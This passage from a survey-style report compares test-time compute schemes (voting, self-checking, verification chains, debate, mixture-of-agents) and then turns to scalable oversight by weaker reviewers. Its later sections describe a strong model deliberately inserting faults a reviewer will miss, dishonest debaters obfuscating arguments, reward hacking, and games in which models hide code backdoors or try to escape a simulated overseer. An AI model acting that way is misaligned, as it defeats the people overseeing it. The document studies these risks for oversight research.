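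At 7 billion parameters, picking is no longer significantly worse than counting, but both kinds of rewriting still are. The larger model mostly agreed with the vote, though, so its ninth call added almost nothing. The smallest model picked against the majority on 30 of 150 GSM8K questions, and the largest on only eight. When the pick and the majority differed and one of them was right, the majority was right at least two thirds of the time for every model and benchmark. The smallest model picked badly partly because it chose whichever answer came first about three quarters of the time.

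Self-refinement was as accurate as a single chain of thought in five of the six settings and slightly less accurate in the sixth, although it used about five to six times as many tokens. Voting is more accurate because it uses the extra tokens for fresh attempts, which do improve the answer.

These results cover only small models and mathematics tasks, and Mirzaei used one prompt per scheme. The comparison between best-of-N and voting also depends on how answers that ran out of space are treated. With the 7B model, best-of-N scored 2.4 points below voting at equal compute on all 150 MATH-500 questions, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 where the model finished an answer under every scheme. Self-criticism also has less room to help in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, than in essay writing, where a critique can lead to many small improvements.

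Larger models have done better. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of OpenAI's o1-Preview by drawing many answers and having the model verify each one. This shows that self-checking can keep improving results as its compute budget grows, but a comparison with a different model doesn't establish that the checks used the compute better than more votes would have. Simhadri's agents, described earlier, gained ten points on GSM8K from one call that reviewed the answer. That call added under 30% to the tokens per question, while even three votes would have tripled them. A single review can therefore be worthwhile when the token budget is too small for voting.

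### Certifying an answer or declining to give one

A check can also leave the question unanswered. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a verification chain called Theoria on open models. One model answers the question, and a second, the formaliser, rewrites the answer as a series of steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or something given in the question. Model judges then examine the steps, and a filter overrules objections it classifies as pedantic. The system repairs failed steps and tries again until it certifies the answer or declines to answer.

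The strongest configuration ran three times on each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions. The solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system certified 105 of the 300 attempts, and 92 of those answers were right, for 87.6% precision at 35% coverage. On the 2025 AIME, precision rose from 48.9% to 94.7%, but the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On MATH-500, where the solver was already right 96.7% of the time, precision rose by 1.8 points and coverage fell by 13 points.

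On the GPQA questions, wrong answers fell from 131 to 13 and right answers from 169 to 92, with 195 attempts left unanswered. By the earlier rule for refusals, and ignoring the cost of compute, this tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a refusal.

A voting scheme can also abstain, by answering only when enough runs agree. The chain wrote 44,761 tokens per question and a single solver run wrote 5,284, so Gupta and colleagues compared the chain with eight votes. All eight votes agreed on 35 of the 100 questions and were right on 29, a precision of 82.9% at the same coverage as the chain. The chain's precision was 4.8 points higher, but the interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either scheme could be better. The comparison also favors the chain, because it counts only the tokens written and the chain reads far more than it writes. If all tokens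 are counted, the same budget would cover 19 votes.

With 30 votes, which used 1.57 times the chain's total tokens, unanimous answers covered 41% of questions and were right 92.7% of the time. These figures exclude runs that returned no answer. If those runs count as disagreement, 30 votes give the same 82.9% at 35% coverage as eight votes do.

Most of the refusals seem to have little to do with doubt about the answer. In a separate run on 100 questions with a weaker configuration, 12 attempts crashed or stalled. Of the other 88, 52 ended before reaching a judge because the formaliser never produced a valid series of steps. It often put the label of a fact where the answer should go. On the AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts failed to finish, and the system recorded only two actual declines. Replacing just the formaliser with another model raised coverage on GPQA from 14.5% to 30.0%. A buyer should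 therefore count crashes, malformed steps and rejections by a judge separately, because the first two are engineering faults that may be easy to fix. These faults may also account for some of the gain in precision, if the formaliser succeeds mainly on easy questions.

A right answer doesn't show that the certified argument is sound. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified chains to outside models without the answer key. These auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the chains, depending on how their verdicts were combined, although 87.6% had right answers. The one auditor that read every chain rejected 25 whose answers were right. It cited missing support more often than false steps, and some of those objections may be unfair because the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain. No human or formal proof checker resolved the disagreements. Cheaper open models accepted about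 89 to 94% of the chains, but they agreed on which ones to reject hardly more often than they would by chance, so their approval is weak evidence.

### Checks with different blind spots

A model that misreads a question while answering it may well misread it again while checking. Its f is then highest on the questions where its p is lowest, and having the same model check the answer adds little. Checks that run a program or apply the rules of logic don't depend on how the model read the question.

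Formal proof checkers such as Lean are the extreme case. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, so f is zero and the limit disappears. A low t then only increases the number of draws needed, as long as the model can write at least one correct proof that the checker can accept. The user still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, and translating the problem can be hard. Gupta and colleagues suggest having Lean check some of their chains, which would show how often the judges and the auditors are wrong.

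Unit tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that they can miss edge cases, and that verifiers for mathematics often reject some valid answers, which lowers t. Tests work best when written by someone who understands the task. If the model writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the program. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people, and expect that model-written tests could widen the gap between passing and being correct.

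Small models can also use tools for part of the checking. In *T1* (2025), the tools filter out wrong solutions before a verifier chooses among the rest. For a simple case where the generator is right half the time, the paper proves that catching more wrong answers always makes best-of-N more accurate.

Some checks leave a record that is useful even if voting gives equally good answers. A vote leaves only a count, which doesn't show where the reasoning might have gone wrong. A failed test identifies an input on which the program breaks, and a verification chain lists the claims an answer depends on. In Theoria's record of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, each of the 16 steps has its own justification, so a reader who doubts one step can check it without redoing the rest. The record also shows that a judge rejected the second step over a shortened label and that the filter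 overrode the rejection.

The record can help users decide which answers to trust. Theoria records when it had to add an assumption, such as a choice of units, to accept a step. In the GPQA runs, 52 of the 54 answers certified without added assumptions were right, compared with 40 of the 51 certified with them. Someone who can tolerate only a few errors could accept just the first group, which covers 18% of attempts, and send the others to a person along with the list of added assumptions.

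## What debate and mixture-of-agents buy

In debate and mixture-of-agents, a model reads other answers and then writes a new one, so it can use a correct step from an answer that is wrong overall. Voting alone can't do this because it only counts final answers, and neither can a verifier, which only accepts or rejects an answer. Reading the other answers takes extra compute. Debate here means that models of similar strength exchange answers and then vote. The next section covers debate before a weaker judge.

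### Counting the calls and the rereading

Suppose a question has 200 tokens and every reply has 500. In a debate with three instances and three rounds, each instance first answers alone. In the second round, it reads the question and all three first-round answers, a total of 1,700 tokens. In the third, it reads those 1,700 tokens again plus the three second-round answers, a total of 3,200. Over the nine calls, the model writes 4,500 tokens and reads 15,300. If it instead answered the question nine times independently, it would also write 4,500 tokens but read only 1,800.

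The largest mixture-of-agents that Wunderlich and colleagues report has five proposers and four layers. The first five calls read only the question. The ten calls in the middle layers and the final aggregator read the question and five answers, which come to 2,700 tokens per call. In total, the 16 calls read 30,700 tokens and write 8,000.

The next table gives the time and money each scheme takes, as multiples of one run. The time column uses Wunderlich and colleagues' hardware estimates, and the money column uses GPT-6 Astra's prices without caching discounts.

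| Scheme | Calls | All tokens | Machine time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Debate, three instances and three rounds | 9 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Mixture-of-agents, five proposers and four layers | 16 | 55 | 20 | 26 |

A fair test would therefore compare this debate with 11 votes if machine time is the scarce resource, or with 28 if all tokens count equally.

### A study in which exchange beat voting

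Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. These were the best results with up to about 20 times the compute of one run.

| Scheme | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One run | – | 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 instances, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

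Per 1,000 questions, the largest mixture-of-agents costs as much as 19,000 extra runs and avoids 71 failures, or about 270 extra runs per failure avoided. A smaller mixture, with three proposers and two layers, makes four calls per question and reached 70.1%. It avoids 58 failures, at about 70 extra runs each if it costs about as much as five runs per question. Moving from there to the largest mixture costs another 15,000 runs and avoids 13 more failures, at about 1,150 runs each. At 6 cents a run, that is $69 per additional failure avoided, and the 1.3-point difference could easily be noise.

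Adding instances improved debate more reliably than adding rounds did. Accuracy rose up to four instances and then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two instances and made no noticeable difference with more. Mixture-of-agents did best with one more proposer than layers. All three configurations that followed this rule were on the frontier for MMLU-Pro, and two were on it for another benchmark, BBH, and for the 8B model.

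The proposers need to be strong. In the largest mixture, replacing the 70B aggregator with the 8B model lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while replacing the proposers lowered it to 52.9%. No scheme using only the 8B model reached 53%, so running the 70B model once is the better first step for anyone who can.

The researchers also sorted the questions by how often the 70B model solved them in 20 single runs. The table compares one run with the average of all configurations that used 15 to 20 times as much compute. The last column assumes 16.5 extra runs per question.

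| Questions | One run | 15–20 times the cost | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Extra runs per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (solved over 75% of the time) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% | 750 |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% | 190 |
| Hard (solved under 25% of the time) | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% | 180 |

Accuracy rises by the most percentage points on hard questions, so avoiding a failure there takes about a quarter as much compute as on easy ones. But the model still gets 83% of the hard questions wrong, which is too many for someone who needs dependable answers. The extra compute removes a much larger share of the errors on easy questions. These averages include voting and self-refinement, so they don't show how much exchanging answers contributed.

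### A larger study in which it did not

Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate between three instances of a model with a vote among nine answers from the same model. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters and ran more than 5,500 experiments, most of them on 100 problems each.

| Task | One run | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
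| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that are right) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

On the first four tasks, debate and voting differ significantly only on CommonsenseQA, where voting is more accurate. Part of the gap on biographies comes from the scoring, which pools claims from nine independent biographies but only three debated ones. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, so it is the worse choice even when the two tie in accuracy.

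Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. The researchers varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models and averaged the results over the first four tasks.

| Rounds | Calls | Accuracy | Extra calls per failure avoided, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain vote) | 3 | 84.6% | – |
| 2 | 6 | 87.2% | 115 |
| 3 | 9 | 87.4% | 1,500 |
| 4 | 12 | 87.5% | 3,000 |
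| 5 | 15 | 87.0% | More failures |

The actual compute rises even faster, because each later call processes a longer transcript. The changes after the second round are small enough to be noise.

The study's main hypothesis was that debate works through diversity, and the researchers tested this in three ways. Varying the sampling temperature across instances made no difference. Giving instances personas, such as a Zen master or a chess grandmaster, lowered average accuracy on the first four tasks from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas did more harm than three very different ones, so role-playing itself seems to cause the loss.

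Mixing models helped, but voting was enough to get the benefit. On knowledge tasks, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more, and votes among the same models gained even more. Across 80 three-model teams, debate scored 1.04 points below a vote among nine answers from the same models (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate significantly beat the vote for one type of four-model team on MMLU, by 2.8 points, but this was one of 20 such comparisons and could be chance.

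### Why exchange may leave beliefs unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an instance's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the instance reads the other answers equals its present value.

In their model, a belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An instance gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. It then adds one unit of weight to an answer for every instance that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose three identical instances each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are right, so after one exchange the expected weight on the right answer is 7.8 out of 13, which is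 still 60%. If all three are right, the right answer's share rises to 69%, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 46%. Over many debates, these rises and falls cancel out.

The exchange doesn't improve the final vote either. A vote among the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one exchange, the vote is right 64.6% of the time, because the answers now all draw on the same evidence and tend to be wrong together. A vote among six independent answers, which takes the same number of calls as the exchange, would be right 68.3% of the time.

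The proof assumes that the list of possible answers is fixed, that instances update only by counting, and that each instance's belief equals the average belief of those it reads. Identical instances meet the last condition if they all read one another, but may not if they are arranged in a ring and each reads only its neighbours. If the models differ, individual beliefs can change, but the group's combined belief still stays the same on average if all the models read one another and their beliefs have equal total weight.

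The proof depends most on the counting assumption, which makes a wrong answer with a flawed derivation exactly as persuasive as a right answer with a sound one. The case for debate is that models can tell the two apart. If they can, belief drifts towards the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this for instances that report confidence scores correlated with being right, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves it for models trained to be good at criticising the other answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by T. Hu, Tan and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote among the first answers if at least one of them points strongly to the truth. The counting-based proof also doesn't carry over directly to creative work, which has no fixed list of answers to count, as *Creative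 Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out.

In practice, debate can raise or lower a model's accuracy, though the average effect over many models may be neutral. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, 7.6% of cases changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, so reading the other answers helped on balance. Choi and colleagues report that accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, but their curves start at round 1, which in their numbering comes after the first exchange. On GSM8K, single runs of Qwen2.5-7B were right 87.1% of the time, while the five debating instances averaged 77.4% in round 1. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered this model's accuracy.

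Choi and colleagues also compared a vote among five answers with a debate that used 15 calls. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with the vote and 73.8% with the debate. The vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two were nearly equal, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate, though the vote used a third of the calls.

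In a modified debate, each instance kept any right answer it reached, which requires the answer key. This raised the average to about 83%, showing how much debate could gain if models reliably recognised a right answer. Two versions that steered instances towards the majority view also beat ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than the plain vote.

### Why the studies disagree

Wunderlich and colleagues measured compute in estimated machine time, so rereading text adds little to the total. Counting all tokens would raise the total for their mixture-of-agents but probably wouldn't change the ranking, because voting levelled off at about ten answers and would gain little from a budget of 55 votes instead of 20. The choice of unit matters more for Ferreira and colleagues' debates, where the two schemes tie if only generated tokens count and debate loses if input tokens count too.

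Reading other instances' messages can also leave an instance less room to reason. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) gave each instance a fixed window for both reading and writing. With a window of 1,500 tokens, a 200-token question and 300-token messages, an instance has 700 tokens left for reasoning in a group of three, but only 100 in a group of five. Across five open models and four tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the window was large. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues, who found the opposite ranking, did not impose this shared limit on reading and writing.

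Ferreira and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, so the benchmark doesn't explain the disagreement. The 23 models they tested averaged 60.8% with debate and 62.8% with nine votes. Two weak models account for about two thirds of that gap. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, scored 70% alone, 70% with debate and 71% with voting. But the choice of model can matter a great deal. Yoa and colleagues compared seven votes with a debate between three instances. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with voting and 74.8% with debate. On the hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.7% with voting and 86.4% with debate, but debate used 2.5 times as many tokens.

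The configurations also differed. Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison used three rounds of debate, although their own results show that the third adds almost nothing. Comparing a two-round debate with six votes would have been fairer to debate. Wunderlich and colleagues picked each scheme's best configuration on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. This tends to favor debate and mixture-of-agents, which each have two settings to vary and so had more chances to benefit from luck than voting, which has only one.

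Some of the differences are within the margin of error. Each accuracy in Wunderlich and colleagues' study is uncertain by about three points either way. If we compare the methods question by question and assume 130 disagreements per 1,000 questions, as in the earlier example, the interval would be −0.9 to 3.5 points for debate's 1.3-point lead over voting and 0.5 to 4.9 points for mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead. The mixture-of-agents interval doesn't adjust for picking the best configuration.

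The method used to extract final answers can also reverse the result. On GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7% under Choi and colleagues' method. Under the method from an earlier debate paper, the same model scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate.

These studies give little reason to use debate instead of voting. The case for mixture-of-agents is somewhat better, but it rests mainly on one study, and Ferreira and colleagues didn't test it. The most similar method that Choi and colleagues tested was a debate in which a central instance combines the answers each round. With both of their main models, it scored lower on average than a single run.

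### Predicting which questions debate will help

Even if debate gains nothing on average, it could be worth using for the right questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a single run, three votes, and a seven-call debate between two instances with a moderator, giving each scheme the same limit of 960 generated tokens. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with a single run, 40.3% with three votes and 43.7% with debate. Always picking a scheme that would succeed, where one existed, would have scored 57.7%, 14 points above debate alone. The gap was nearly the same for Ministral 3 8B.

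Part of that headroom is due to chance, because three runs of the same scheme would also have given different results, and a perfect chooser would have gained from those differences too.

The researchers then checked whether disagreement among the three votes could predict when debate would help. The table shows how often debate corrected a wrong voted answer from Llama and how often it made a correct one wrong.

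| The three votes | Questions | Debate corrected the answer | Debate spoiled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate is fairly safe when all three votes differ, because there is seldom a correct answer for it to overturn. But 31 of the 47 corrections (66%) came on questions where two or all three votes agreed, and across those two groups debate did slightly more harm than good. Within either group, disagreement can't be used to tell the useful debates from the harmful ones.

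Llama scored 45.0% when it debated only the questions on which all three votes differed, compared with 43.7% when it always debated. Ministral scored 50.7% with the same rule, compared with 49.0% when it always voted. The intervals for both gains include zero, and the rule captured only 11% (Llama) and 19% (Ministral) of what a perfect choice between voting and debate would have gained. The rule is still cheaper than always debating. At the researchers' prices, three votes cost $1.33 per 1,000 questions and debate costs $3.19. Llama's votes all differed on a quarter of questions, so voting on every question and debating only those costs about $2.12.

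Yoa and colleagues use the model's own token probabilities instead of votes. One instance answers and consults others only if those probabilities indicate low confidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, this method reached 87.2% accuracy with 1,100 tokens per question, while voting over seven answers reached 86.4% with 5,200. But in their data from two models, 14.5% of the most confident answers were wrong, and consulting others only when in doubt would leave those errors uncorrected.

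### What this leaves for frontier models

None of these studies tests a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Wunderlich and colleagues used only models that do not reason at length before answering. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a frontier model makes too few errors on these benchmarks for debate to show a gain.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) provides the closest evidence on stronger reasoning models. It compares one long run with several multi-model schemes given the same total number of reasoning tokens, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and two open models. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single run 29.0%. With 500 tokens, debate averaged 38.0% and the single run 39.0%. At larger budgets, the single run was best or statistically tied for best. The Gemini results are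 less certain because those models didn't reliably use the number of tokens they were given.

Tran and Kiela argue that we should expect this, because a message from one model to another can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. They add that splitting the work may still help if a model handles a long text badly. The argument is also limited because a mathematics problem already contains all the information needed to solve it. The difficulty is in the computation, which several models might divide between them.

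For tasks that a frontier model already gets right about 94% of the time, the closest evidence comes from Wunderlich and colleagues' group of easy questions, where avoiding one failure took 750 extra runs. If that rate held for these tasks, avoiding a failure would cost $45 at 6 cents a run. A buyer would also need to check whether a higher effort setting or a few votes could prevent the same failures for less.

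Ferreira and colleagues' results contain one hint that stronger models make better use of debate. In three-model teams of only their strongest models, debate beat the matched vote by 0.44 points, or about four fewer failures per 1,000 tasks. Debate trailed the vote in every other kind of three-model team. If the two schemes disagreed on 5% of tasks, a buyer would need about 20,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.44-point difference.

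## What extra compute buys when the overseer is weaker

The experiments on voting, checking and debate among equals used an answer key for scoring, which an overseer in actual use doesn't have. Suppose a strong model writes changes to a company's software and a cheaper model reviews each one before it goes live. If the reviewer could have written the change itself, it could compare its own version with the submitted one. Otherwise, it has to judge from the code and any arguments other models supply, and nobody learns which verdicts were wrong until something breaks. The strong model may even have inserted a fault on purpose, choosing one the reviewer is likely to miss.

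Extra compute raises a weaker overseer's catch rate (the share of bad outputs it flags) at a given false alarm rate (the share of good outputs it flags). Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer that flags everything catches every bad output. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, an overseer with a 70% catch rate and a 4% false alarm rate flags 35 bad outputs and 38 good ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

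Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI set this balance for its automated code reviewer. They want findings that maximise:

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the finding) − (1 − P) × (harm of a false alarm)

Suppose a real fault would cost $100, checking a finding takes $10 of a developer's time, and a false alarm does $5 of further harm. The finding is then worth showing if the chance that it is correct is above 14%. If the fault would cost only $20, that chance has to be above 60%. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. For checks during training, where no developer has to read the warnings, OpenAI prefers to catch as much as possible.

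Using extra compute to let the judge reason for longer helps it find faults that are within its ability to detect. Running stronger models that argue before the judge lets it draw on their ability, but those models may have an interest in the verdict. Repeating the same review catches faults that the reviewer missed by chance, but not faults it can't detect.

### How debate could keep the judge's work small

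Debate is meant to leave the judge with a small question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

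In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts the computation or names a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, the result Alice gave for it and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. Alice still has to write out every result, and Bob has to find any error among them, so nearly all the compute goes to the debaters.

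The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads every bit correctly. The verdict depends on a single step, so a judge who gets that step wrong reaches the wrong verdict.

More realistic debaters can't compute everything, so it matters how much work arguing honestly takes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines an earlier protocol in which the debaters' work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but they have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For the software change, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

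If debaters break an argument down only where they disagree, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even when both know that there is one. The honest debater may then need an infeasible amount of compute to win, even though the dishonest one needs very little. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in experiments with people.

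In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to name the false one and would be right one time in 100. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 99%, and Alice can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with compute comparable to Alice's.

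This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. If all 100 subclaims are true, Bob can still assign 99% to each, and Alice can accuse him of being off by only one percentage point on any of them. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. The researchers accept these wrong rejections because a dishonest prover could make an unstable argument look just as good. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

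### Early experiments and hidden information

Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate later worked with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about long passages that the judge couldn't see. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without debate. The same year, Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. In those tasks, debate did not significantly beat having the weak judge answer alone.

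Some of the gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence from a passage the judge couldn't see. Usually, though, an overseer can see the whole output but can't tell whether it is right. Kenton and colleagues' tasks are closer to that situation.

### When one critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues tested such a situation on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Their baseline was consultancy, in which one model gives an answer and argues for it without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly.

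| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
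| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that gained, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The other two pairings met neither condition. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict under consultancy, it had checked the answer itself 67 to 82% of the time. With a critic present, this fell to between 16 and 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer can test both conditions on a small sample before paying for a critic.

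The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the gain. In the pairings that showed a gain, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94 to 99% of the time, so a buyer who wants one verdict per answer can pay for one critique and skip the rebuttals. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not match debate. The researchers have not run that comparison on the logic puzzles, where the gains were largest.

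Further rounds of debate may help more when the judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares showing the judge an answer alone, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each added turn kept the verdicts more reliable during training. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of training with the normal judge and no rebuttal, so more compute for the debaters can partly make up for a weaker judge.

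Very weak judges may also do better with an easier format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models advising a judge work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The result comes from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method also depends on the advisers not making the same error, because if they do, the judge sees only that they agree.

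### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an obscure scientific or technological topic, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

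Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore corrected false beliefs, but it didn't make people reliable judges. With about 90 people in the debate group, the 95% interval around 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

More confident judgments were more often correct, though. Across all judgments by people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3%. Among the 27.6% of those judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, it was 75.0%. If a one-in-four error rate is tolerable, an operator could accept the confident verdicts and pay for a closer review of the rest.

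The effect of debate on model judges depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance. The strongest of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. Gemma's result suggests that using a tiny judge to save money is risky.

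### What a capability gap does to oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and its opponent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent, based on its results against the other models.

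The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected the plotted ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rise as its ability grows, and level off once further ability no longer helps. The table gives their estimates of oversight success when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability.

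| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from breaking out | 9.4% |

Debate leads mostly because its rules let a judge who picks a side at random win half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. These figures are also extrapolations from the fitted lines. They account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed.

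How quickly success rates change with model ability may be more useful to know than the rates themselves. In debate, better judges won more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a malfunction that worked.

None of this shows what an extra dollar of review buys, because Engels and colleagues varied the model and not its compute. To measure how Elo changes with compute, someone would have to test the same overseer at several review budgets against a fixed opponent and fit its rating to the budget. Suppose each doubling of the budget added 50 points. Going from winning 10% of games to winning half would take 382 points, or about 200 times the compute. If the opponent also gained 50 points per doubling and used 200 times its original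 compute, the overseer would be back at 10%. A buyer would need to know how many points each side gains per doubling, as well as the overseer's false alarm rate on harmless work.

### Catch rate against review compute

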